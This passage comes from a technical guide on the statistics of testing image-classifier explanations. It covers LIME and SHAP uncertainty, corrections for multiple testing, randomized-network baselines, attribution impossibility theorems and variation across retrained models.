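With τ = 0.1 and v = 0.25, the standard errors are:

| Photographs | Perturbations of each | Runs of the classifier | One photograph's score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The extra runs should go to more perturbations if the goal is to explain a single diagnosis, and to more photographs if the goal is to measure how much a classifier relies on grass. Averaging across photographs also requires the marked regions, because automatic software might use "region 7" for the grass in one photograph and the cow's ear in another.

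### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP normally give the coefficients without showing how much another random draw might change them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, added this information by treating both methods as Bayesian regressions, which they call BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Their model of the output for a combination z is

f(z) = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d + ε,

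where the error ε follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z), so images with a higher weight have to fit more closely. The prior for the coefficients is centred on zero with variance σ², and the prior for σ² contains almost no information. Combining these priors with the outputs gives a probability distribution for each coefficient. Its centre is the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score for the same weights, and the middle 95% is the credible interval. If the model and the priors are right, the coefficient lies in that interval with 95% probability.

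In most regressions, ε stands for noise in the measurements. An ordinary image classifier is deterministic, so here ε is the misfit of the linear model, the part of the classifier's behaviour that adding up the regions can't reproduce. For the cow and the grass, the best additive fit with equal weights gives these values:

| | Neither | Cow only | Grass only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
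| Classifier | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Additive fit | −0.025 | 0.525 | 0.325 | 0.875 |
| Difference | 0.075 | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0.075 |

The difference in every cell is a quarter of the interaction, and running more perturbations doesn't reduce it. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients falls to zero, while the variance of ε converges to the squared error of the best linear model.

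A score can therefore be useless even when its credible interval is narrow. For the earlier classifier, which gives the label only when exactly one factor is present, both coefficients are zero and the additive fit is off by 0.5 in every cell. With 10,000 equally weighted perturbations, each interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.02, so the tester would confidently conclude that neither factor matters. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this weakness with LIME and SHAP, and they use the distribution of ε to measure an explanation's quality. A tester should report the size of the misfit next to the interval.

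The method also predicts how many more perturbations an explanation needs. After S initial perturbations, the number still to run for a 95% interval is

G = 4s²/(π̄ × [W/1.96]²) − S,

where s² is the weighted average squared misfit and π̄ is the average weight. The 4 appears because each region is on half the time, and a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4.

Slack and colleagues describe W as the width of the interval, but their derivation sets W/1.96 equal to the standard deviation of the coefficient. That makes W the distance from the centre to one end, or half the width. Suppose that 200 initial perturbations give s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5. For an interval of ±0.02,

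G = 4 × 0.02/(0.5 × [0.02/1.96]²) − 200 = 1,337.

A tester who wanted a full width of 0.02 and entered W = 0.02 would get an interval twice as wide as intended. The correct entry is 0.01, which requires 5,947 more perturbations. The paper also calls s² a sum of squared errors, although its definition divides the sum by the number of perturbations. Entering the sum in this example would raise G from 1,337 to more than 300,000.

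On images of handwritten digits, the predicted numbers of perturbations gave intervals close to the requested widths. For the stricter requirements, the predicted number ranged from about 200 to 20,000 depending on the image, so a single setting would be wasteful for some images and too low for others.

To test the credible intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 perturbations and checked how often they contained the coefficient estimated from 10,000. The photographs had 20 regions each and came from four ImageNet classes:

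| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 91.4% to 94.8% | 89.2% to 94.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.2% to 97.2% | 90.1% to 98.4% |
| Tables of personal data | 95.5% to 96.9% | 87.9% to 89.6% |

The BayesLIME intervals contain the true value close to the nominal 95% of the time. The BayesSHAP intervals are often too narrow, and for photographs of broccoli they missed the true value 10.8% of the time instead of 5%. The "true" value here is the linear fit to the same image, so the check covers only the error from using too few perturbations. The results would be equally good if the linear model fitted badly or black patches distorted every output.

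### Intervals for Shapley estimates

Covert and Lee calculate the uncertainty of KernelSHAP without a Bayesian model. When they repeatedly explained one prediction from census data, almost all of the error came from random sampling rather than bias, and the variance fell in proportion to 1/n for n sampled combinations. Their method makes several separate estimates from m combinations each while the main calculation is running, then multiplies the variance between them by m/n to estimate the variance of the final result. If estimates from 100 combinations have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error for 2,000 combinations is 0.05 × √(100/2,000) = 0.011.

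One suggested rule is to stop when the largest standard error is below some small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This is sensible for ranking regions but less useful when all the scores are close to zero, because the gap is then tiny and the software keeps running to separate regions that hardly matter.

Covert and Lee also pair each random combination with its complement, which turns every "on" region off and every "off" region on. On four tabular datasets, this made KernelSHAP between 2.5 and 14 times faster. The complement is the mirror image of the earlier design and helps for the same reason. Two-factor interactions cancel within each pair, so they no longer add random error to the scores.

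Shapley scores have another source of random error if the software also draws the replacements at random. Merrick and Taly propose drawing a new replacement and a new order of adding the features for each repeat. The standard deviation of the resulting scores, divided by the square root of the number of repeats, then measures the random error from both draws. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a score of −10 with 100 reference cases, and the 95% interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. For an image, the reference cases would be the patches that replace a region, and a hundred patches may be too few to show whether a score is positive or negative.

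Large effects also cancel out in the hour's small average, since the hour had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

The simplest check is to run the explanation again with different random numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) did this for 120 people in a census dataset, using a classifier that predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. Repeating KernelSHAP changed the share of importance given to age by a median of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for LIME. The correlation between feature rankings from two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

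LIME was therefore about five times as noisy as KernelSHAP, but it also used far fewer inputs. KernelSHAP used 60,000 per explanation (1,500 combinations with 40 background cases each), while LIME used 5,000. The data had only 12 features, which have 4,096 on-off combinations, so KernelSHAP could cover a large share of them. An image with 20 regions has 256 times as many combinations, so the ratio of five may not hold for images.

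Patel's use of the rerun noise applies better to image tests. When he grouped ages into bins, the LIME score for age changed in all six versions of the test, but only two of those changes were larger than the change from running LIME again. An image tester who wants to claim that an edit changed an explanation should likewise first repeat the explanation of the unedited image to see how much it varies.

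### Twenty factors and one false finding

Suppose a classifier ignores all twenty factors being tested, and the tests are independent. At the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. The chance that all twenty avoid one is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A tester who estimated all 1,023 main effects and interactions of ten irrelevant factors would expect about 51 to be significant.

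The largest of many estimated effects is likely to be too high. If twenty factors have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the highest estimate will be about 0.056 on average. Testing the top-ranked factor again on new photographs gives an estimate without this upward bias.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty tests and a significance level of 0.05, a factor counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false finding is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. This holds even when the tests are not independent, as when they all use the same photographs.

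The stricter threshold requires more scenes, but not twenty times as many. An effect now has to be 3.02 standard errors from zero to be significant, and 80% power requires a true effect of 3.86 standard errors. With s = 0.3 and an effect of 0.10, the tester needs 135 scenes instead of 71. (Holm's method, which Patel used, gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.)

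A tester who is only looking for factors worth a closer look may accept a few false findings. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported, counting the share as zero if there are none. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q/m,

where i is its position and q is the acceptable rate. Everything up to that position counts as a discovery. Suppose that five of twenty p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. With q = 0.05, the first five thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure reports four factors. Bonferroni reports one, and a tester who made no correction would report five.

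The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively related ones. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any kind of dependence, but it divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for twenty tests. With these lower thresholds, none of the factors in this example would be significant.

None of these corrections removes bias. If pasting leaves a visible edge around every object, all twenty factors may have p-values so small that they remain significant after correction.

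### Testing patches of an image

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) applies false-discovery control to patches of individual images. For each patch, it tests whether the output for the real image is surprisingly high compared with the outputs when an image generator fills in the patch. Testing only whether the output changes would not work, because almost any pixel change alters a neural network's output slightly.

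Their Interpretability Randomization Test fills in the patch K times and calculates

p = (1 + number of fillings with an output at least as high as the original)/(K + 1).

With 19 fillings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for twenty patches, the tester needs at least 399 fillings of each patch, or 7,980 for one image. Burns and colleagues considered thousands of fillings per patch impractical and used another method for photographs.

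The One-Shot Feature Test fills in each patch only once and subtracts the new output from the original. If the patch doesn't matter, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The test looks for the lowest cut-off c at which

(1 + number of differences of −c or below)/(number of differences of c or above)

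is no more than the acceptable false discovery rate. If 30 patches have a difference of at least 2 and four have a difference of −2 or below, the ratio is 5/30 = 0.17. At a rate of 0.2, all 30 count as important. Even with no negative differences, the test can't report fewer than five patches at this rate, because 1/4 is more than 0.2. It is therefore better suited to a collection of images than to a single photograph with a few regions.

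Burns and colleagues ran this test on 50 ImageNet photographs with a rate of 0.2. It selected 72 of the 222 patches they had drawn by hand and 50 of the 169 drawn by an object detector. The selection was only moderately stable. When they moved the detector's patches diagonally by one pixel, the patches selected both times made up on average 75% of those selected at least once. With 50 patches in each selection, about seven would be replaced.

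In one photograph of an airship, the test selected a patch of empty sky. Filling in the sky lowered the probability of "airship" from 0.970 to 0.811, apparently because the generator had painted something unrealistic. Filling in the airship lowered the probability to 0.052. The test counts both regions as discoveries, so someone still has to look at the filled-in images.

The guarantee for the false discovery rate requires the differences to be independent. Differences for patches from the same photograph are not independent, because they all use the same original output. If that output is unusually high, all the photograph's patches look important together. For independent photographs with up to N patches each, Burns and colleagues prove a weaker limit of N times the chosen rate. With 222 patches in 50 photographs, at least one photograph has five or more, so the limit is at least 5 × 0.2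 = 1, which is uninformative because a false discovery rate can't exceed 1. For the 169 automatic patches, the limit is at least 0.8.

The evidence that the method works under dependence comes from simulations with numerical data. At a target of 0.2, the two tests had actual rates between 0 and 0.212, including when features were correlated. This is encouraging, but photographs may have stronger dependence. A tester who wants the full guarantee can choose one patch from each photograph at random. The guarantee also holds with five patches per photograph if the tester lowers the target to 0.04, but the test then reports either no patches or at least 25.

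### Dead salmon

A well-known demonstration of uncorrected testing comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random numbers, so that it can't have learned anything about film reviews. The researchers compared many summaries of the network's internal activity with whether 300 sentences from reviews were positive or negative, and some of the correlations still had p-values below 0.05. They deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, which they expected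 to remove these results.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't rule out results that beat chance for reasons unrelated to training. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a review was positive from the activity in each layer of the trained BERT. The probe did far better than guessing on every layer, but never significantly better than it did on the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the network. The words of a review carry much of the information about whether it is positive, and random layers preserve that information. In a test of parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the randomized ones.

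The paper argues for comparing against randomized networks rather than guessing, which is too low a standard because it doesn't separate what the network has learned from what is already in the input. The test uses the same formula as the Interpretability Randomization Test, with randomized networks in place of filled-in patches. Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21 = 0.048, and none needs training.

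The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which also occur in image tests:

| Failure | Example in an image test |
| --- | --- |
| Estimation error | Too few photographs or perturbations, or no correction for many tests |
| Misspecification | A linear model of regions that interact strongly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations that fit the outputs equally well |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The effect of black pixels reported as the effect of grass |

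More data reduces the sampling part of estimation error. The other three need a different model, different cells or a more careful claim.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also responds to five other views. One is that better methods will remove each failure without a general statistical framework. The paper replies that many of the improvements, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This dispute is partly about labels, since both sides would make the same improvements.

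Others believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which researchers should look for. The paper doesn't deny this, but points out that the evidence still has to single out that algorithm. Preferring simple explanations helps, but several equally simple ones can remain. For example, a network with two interchangeable pathways has two explanations of the same length.

Another proposal is to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without causal claims. The paper accepts this for questions about what varies together, but not for claims that a component performs a certain step. A counterfactual image test goes beyond description because the tester changes the image. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task. The paper replies that a test of usefulness can also produce a false finding if it has no randomized comparison and no measure of uncertainty.

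### A randomized comparison for grass

To apply the idea to an image test, the tester keeps the classifier's architecture, replaces its weights with random numbers and repeats the test with the same photographs, edits and analysis. A randomized network may produce much smaller logits, so the tester can make the results comparable by dividing the average effect of grass by the standard deviation of each network's outputs across the original scenes. The tester can also ignore the effect's sign, because the "cow" output has no meaning in a randomized network.

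Suppose the standardized effect is 0.40 in the trained classifier and at least 0.40 in 7 of 99 randomized networks. The p-value is (1 + 7)/(99 + 1) = 0.08. Networks with no training sometimes respond as strongly as the trained classifier, perhaps because sand is brighter than grass, so the size of the effect is only weak evidence that the classifier learned to use grass. This doesn't mean the classifier ignores the grass, because the edits did change its output, and the ordinary confidence interval shows by how much.

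For methods that score features, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing how well the scores match the effects of interventions. For LIME, the tester would remove each image region separately and correlate the change in output with the region's score. A high correlation in a randomized network would not be a false finding, because the network still responds to pixels and LIME may describe that response correctly.

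For the question about learning, a more informative comparison is with networks trained on images in which grass is equally common with every animal, as in the crossed training sets of Yang and Kim. Such networks can learn to recognise cows, but grass does not help them tell cows from other animals. If grass has a much larger effect in the original classifier, the likely cause is the link between cows and grass in its training images. Each comparison network needs its own training run, and with 19 networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

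## How model complexity changes what can be concluded

An image classifier may have a few thousand parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or several billion. Estimating the average effect of one factor on one fixed model doesn't require more photographs when the model is larger. Complexity matters when the tester wants to draw conclusions beyond that average, such as what happens in a particular scene or in other models of the same kind.

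### A bound without the number of parameters

The tester never estimates the parameters. Each scene supplies one number, the effect d, and when the output is a probability, d always lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the average of such numbers is likely to be from the true average. For n independent effects that all lie between a and b, the chance of an error of t or more is at most

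2 exp[−2nt²/(b − a)²].

Here b − a = 2, so the limit is 2 exp(−nt²/2). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = 2 ln(40)/t².

For t = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 3.689/0.0025 = 2,951.1, so 2,952 scenes are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the size or design of the classifier.

The earlier formula, (1.96 s/h)², requires only 139 scenes when s = 0.3 and 1,537 when s = 1, the largest standard deviation these effects can have. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it doesn't use s or assume that averages follow a bell curve. It therefore still holds when grass determines the output in a few scenes and has no effect in the rest, the case in which the usual interval can shrink to zero width. With 30 scenes, however, its margin of error is ±0.50, which is too wide to be of much use.

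If the factor can only raise the output, its effects lie between 0 and 1, and 738 scenes are enough. If it can also lower the output, the test needs 2,952 scenes. That number rises to 5,348 if the tester chooses twenty factors in advance and wants all twenty averages to be within 0.05 of their true values, because each average is then allowed only a twentieth of the 5% risk of error.

The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the model and the factor before drawing the scenes. Photographs from the training set don't qualify, because the model was trained to fit them. The bound for one model also doesn't apply if the tester runs fifty classifiers on the same scenes and reports the one with the largest effect. For logits, the tester can use such a bound only if they can state a limit on how large the logits may get.

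Explanations of single images follow a similar pattern. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input value. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that the average is within ε of its long-run value with probability 1 − δ if the number of copies is at least

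C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ),

where G is the largest gradient, d is here the number of input values and C is a constant. The number of parameters is again absent, but a steeper model needs more copies, and doubling G quadruples the requirement. Going from a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels to one of 224 × 224 multiplies d by 49 but raises the requirement by only 35% when δ = 0.05. For a simplified version of LIME, their bound also contains d itself, so the same change would multiply it by about 66 if everything else stayed the same. These bounds are cautious, and both methods needed far fewer samples in the experiments.

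### Opposite effects in different scenes

If a classifier adds a fixed amount to the logit whenever grass is present, testing a single scene would reveal the effect of grass in every scene. A deep network can respond to grass differently depending on the light, the animal's pose and anything else in the picture. Even a huge network may respond to grass in a simple way, but the tester can't assume this in advance.

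If grass raises a classifier's probability of "cow" by 0.4 in half the scenes and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, the average effect is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.4. With 2,952 scenes the standard error is 0.007, so the estimate will almost certainly be very close to zero. That average is correct, but it doesn't show that grass changes the probability by 0.4 in every scene. When Dash and colleagues brightened faces, a correct average likewise didn't show the individual effects.

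The average size of the effect, the mean of |d|, is 0.4 here, which reveals the problem. Each size lies between 0 and 1, so 738 scenes are enough to guarantee an estimate of this average to within 0.05. However, small disturbances from editing no longer cancel. If a meaningless edit moves the output up or down by 0.03 equally often, the average effect is 0 but the average size is 0.03. The tester should therefore compare the average size with that of a control edit.

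The average effect also depends on the mix of scenes, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose the effect is +0.4 in daylight and −0.4 at dusk. If a farm camera takes 80% of its pictures in daylight and the rest at dusk, the average effect over its pictures is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24.

A plot of the individual effects would show two clusters, at +0.4 and −0.4, but not what separates them. Splitting the scenes by light would do so in this example. In a more complicated classifier, the direction could depend on a combination:

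| Effect of grass | Cow standing | Cow lying down | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Dusk | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither light nor pose separates the clusters by itself. The pattern is an interaction of three factors, and designs for many factors are usually based on the assumption that such interactions are small. After any search through many factors, the tester should check the result on scenes not used in the search.

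### Two models with the same attribution

So far, the tester has had the model's outputs for every version of every scene. Many users instead try to infer how a model behaves from an attribution alone, which is the set of scores that a method such as SHAP gives to the features of one input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that this inference can be no better than guessing for a large group of attribution methods.

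The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output there and a reference output. For SHAP the reference is the average output over a collection of replacement inputs:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Linearity means that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. The argument needs this for models that add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Each feature then gets the score of its own function, which by completeness is

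φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)].

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The remaining assumption is richness, which means that the collection of models the user considers possible must include models that behave one way near the input and very differently further away. A collection of straight lines isn't rich, because a line has the same slope everywhere. Neural networks easily meet the condition, since they can bend in many places.

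A small example shows how these assumptions combine. Let the only relevant feature be the greenness of the ground, from 0 to 1. The photograph has a greenness of 0.5, and the replacement values are spread evenly over the whole range. The user wants to know what a slightly greener ground would do to the output. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Output from 0.4 to 0.6 | Output elsewhere | Score for greenness | Slightly greener ground |
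| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.6 throughout | 0.35 | 0.2 | No change |
| Rising | Rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Higher output |
| Falling | Falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Lower output |
| Flat, higher elsewhere | 0.6 throughout | 0.725 | −0.1 | No change |

Every model has an output of 0.6 for the photograph. In the first three, the average output over all values of greenness is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40, so the score is 0.6 − 0.40 = 0.2. The score is the same whether greener ground raises the output, lowers it or does nothing. The last model shows the same freedom from the other side. It behaves exactly like the first one near the photograph, but its different outputs elsewhere change the score to −0.1. (The jumps at 0.4 and 0.6 keep the arithmetic simple, and a network could replace them with steep slopes.)

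Integrated Gradients has the same difficulty. With a reference greenness of 0, its score is 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 for the first three models.

To turn the example into a statement about errors, suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the model responds to slightly greener ground. The rule may involve chance, and it answers "responds" with probability p when the score is 0.2. Its sensitivity is the probability of answering "responds" when the model does respond, and its specificity is the probability of answering "doesn't respond" when the model doesn't. For the rising model the rule is right with probability p, and for the flat model with probability 1 − p. If sensitivity and specificity refer to the least favourable model of each kind, then

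sensitivity + specificity ≤ p + (1 − p) = 1.

Tossing a coin instead of using the score would also give a total of 1. No rule can do better, because any rule has to treat two models with the same score the same way. Calculating the score more precisely doesn't help either, since the scores in the table are already exact.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to common uses of attributions. One is deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the grass behind a cow. Another is recourse, or finding out what a person could change to get a different decision.

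### Worst cases and typical networks

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses an average-case result to address the possibility that a rule fails for one awkward pair of models but works for nearly all the models that people train. In the greenness example, if rising and flat models are equally likely to have each possible score, the rule returns "responds" equally often for both groups, so its average sensitivity and specificity again add up to 1 and the failure doesn't depend on any single awkward model.

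The score helps if it tends to differ between the two groups. Suppose that 80% of the rising models but only 30% of the flat ones score above 0.1. A rule that answers "responds" above 0.1 then has an average sensitivity of 0.8 and an average specificity of 0.7, which is well above guessing. So in the average case, whether the score helps depends on which models training produces, and we can't determine that by mathematics alone.

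Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples. Using several networks guards against mistaking a quirk of one training run for a general failure. But ten networks are too few to estimate precisely how common a failure is. If it occurred in five of ten networks, the 95% Wilson interval for its frequency would run from 24% to 76%.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related conclusion with a different method. They start with all the functions the model could be and keep those that give the observed prediction for one input. From these, they keep the functions that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative only if this last step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well its functions can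 fit random labels.

By this standard, SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. They become informative under stronger assumptions, such as shallow trees for SHAP, or small gradients that change slowly for gradient explanations. The developer can also vouch that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

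Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions the explanations are meaningless for auditing. This seems too strong, because they judge an explanation by whether it makes the set of possible models simpler, and a user can learn something useful even when it doesn't. For example, knowing a network's exact output for one more photograph would leave the set of differentiable functions as complex as before, but it would be useful to somebody who cared about that photograph. The analysis also concerns tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave its implications for image classification to future work.

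### Running the model directly

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores for one input. It doesn't apply to someone who runs the model on the changed inputs. In the greenness example, two more runs separate the first three models:

| Model | Greenness 0.45 | Greenness 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rising | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Falling | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A counterfactual image test evaluates the model directly, since the tester observes both outputs and makes a claim about the difference between them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct, repeated evaluation, and report that once the user has defined the task concretely, it can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

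A tester can use repeated runs of a classifier to answer a question about feature importance only if the question is specific. "Does the classifier use the grass?" is too vague. The tester has to specify the changes to the image, the scenes, the output and the size of effect that matters, and must be able to run the model as often as necessary. Repeated runs can answer a question such as this: "Does replacing this grass with dry grass, in photographs from this farm, lower the probability of 'cow' by more than 0.1?"

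The number of runs needed depends on how common the behaviour is. If 5% of possible replacements for the grass change the label, a tester needs to try about 60 at random to have a 95% chance of finding one that does, by the rule of three. If only one in 10,000 changes the label, the tester needs about 30,000. A complex model can behave oddly on only a very small set of images, and random testing will probably miss them.

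Knowing that the output can't change abruptly makes the search much easier. Suppose the output never changes by more than twice the change in greenness. Twenty evenly spaced runs then determine the output to within 0.05 over the whole range from 0 to 1, because every greenness value is within 0.025 of a run. Without the limit, the output could take any value between two runs. The same grid needs 400 runs for two factors and 8,000 for three, so this approach works only for a few factors.

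The theorem is relevant again when a tester uses a result to answer a question the runs didn't cover. An average effect of 0.20 for replacing grass with sand doesn't determine the effect of replacing it with snow, or the effect in a particular photograph. Rich classes of models contain networks with the same average effect for sand but different effects in those other cases.

### What one trained model can support

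A claim that a type of network relies on grass, or that a training method reduces this reliance, is about the average effect over all the models that the same procedure could produce, which is the last of the three estimands described at the start. Testing one trained model can't support such a claim, however many scenes the tester uses, because it doesn't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

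With R independently retrained models, all tested on the same n scenes, the effect in model r and scene i is

dᵣᵢ = β + aᵣ + bᵢ + eᵣᵢ.

Here β is the average over models and scenes, aᵣ is the model's departure from it, bᵢ is the scene's departure, and eᵣᵢ is what remains for that model in that scene. The variance of the overall average is

σ²(model)/R + σ²(scene)/n + σ²(rest)/(Rn).

Adding scenes shrinks only the last two terms. The table uses the earlier standard deviation of 0.06 between training runs. It sets σ²(scene) to 0.05 and σ²(rest) to 0.04, which keeps the standard deviation between scenes for a single model at 0.3.

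| Models | Scenes | Runs (two per scene) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.015 |

Testing five models on 100 scenes each gives a more precise answer than testing one model on 10,000, and takes a twentieth as many runs. However, training the four extra models may take far more compute than those runs. If the model is very large, training more may be infeasible, and the tester should then limit the claim to the one model tested.

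The spread between the models' averages leaves out the variation between scenes, as it did in the earlier case of forty classifiers run on the same ten photographs. The tester has to add σ²(scene)/n, estimated from the differences between scenes.

A difference between two models with different architectures may reflect only variation between training runs. Suppose one ResNet has a grass effect of 0.20 and one vision transformer has an effect of 0.12. If both types vary equally, the standard error of the 0.08 difference from training alone is √2 × 0.06 = 0.085, so another pair of training runs could easily reverse the order. Detecting a true difference of 0.08 with 80% power would take about nine models of each type, even with unlimited scenes.

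### How much models disagree

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) compared SHAP explanations from five kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets. Four were tree-based and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. The comparison included only cases for which all five made the same prediction. Repeating KernelSHAP on one model gave a variance of 0.007, while the variance between models was 0.145, about twenty times as large. An interval that covers only KernelSHAP's random error would therefore be a poor guide to the SHAP values of another, equally plausible model.

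The rank correlation between two models' feature scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models, but only 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. For income predictions from census data, one tree model's most important features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation. For logistic regression they were education, sex and age, although both models made the same predictions for these people.

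These figures can't supply a value for σ²(model) in the formula above, because the models differ mainly in type. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to model type rather than randomness in training, citing a test in which XGBoost, one of the tree models, gave identical rankings with different random seeds. That test is weak evidence about retraining in general, because XGBoost's default settings use all the data and features for every tree, so changing the seed probably had no effect. Neural networks did vary, with an average correlation of 0.55 between pairs and 34.4% of comparisons below 0.5. Thackshanaramana attributes this variation to random starting values and training order. The only image result, a rate of 32.2% on handwritten digits, is preliminary.

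An older study deals with images and with retraining itself. In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, each from a different random start. The copies were about equally accurate, from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, the researchers computed a map of the important pixels from every network and divided the strength of the average map by the strength of the variation between maps. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks outweigh what they have in common. They did the same with two other architectures:

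| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

GradCAM produces coarse maps from a network's internal layers, which probably helps explain its stability. SHAP has the lowest ratios, but Woerl and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it a bad method. A method that describes each network faithfully will also show how the networks differ. LIME's random perturbations may also add some noise.

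In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, adding layers lowered the ratio and adding width raised it. Adding nonlinear steps, which let a network do more than add up weighted inputs, also lowered it sharply. Different kinds of complexity therefore had different effects in these networks, and a network with more parameters can be more or less stable depending on whether they make it deeper or wider.

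Starting every ResNet18 from the same initial values raised the gradient ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also matters. Averaging the maps of R networks multiplies the ratio by √R, so averaging over 30 ResNet18 networks raises the SHAP ratio from 0.39 to about 2.1. The average describes what such networks tend to learn, so it is not a substitute for a particular network's own map when the goal is to explain that network.

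More recent results on stability across random seeds are mixed. *CASE* (2025) retrained DenseNet-201, an image classifier, with five seeds and ranked several explanation methods by how well they distinguished between classes. The ranking stayed consistent. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses attribution maps to locate the parts of images that models use as shortcuts. Its main correlations were highly stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and a third measure was slightly less stable. But *Signal or noise?*, which studied electrocardiograms rather than images, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks trained with different seeds.

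These results are compatible because a single map contains thousands of pixel scores, and much of their variation can cancel out when researchers combine them into a summary over many images. An average factor effect is also a summary, so it may well vary less between training runs than the maps do.

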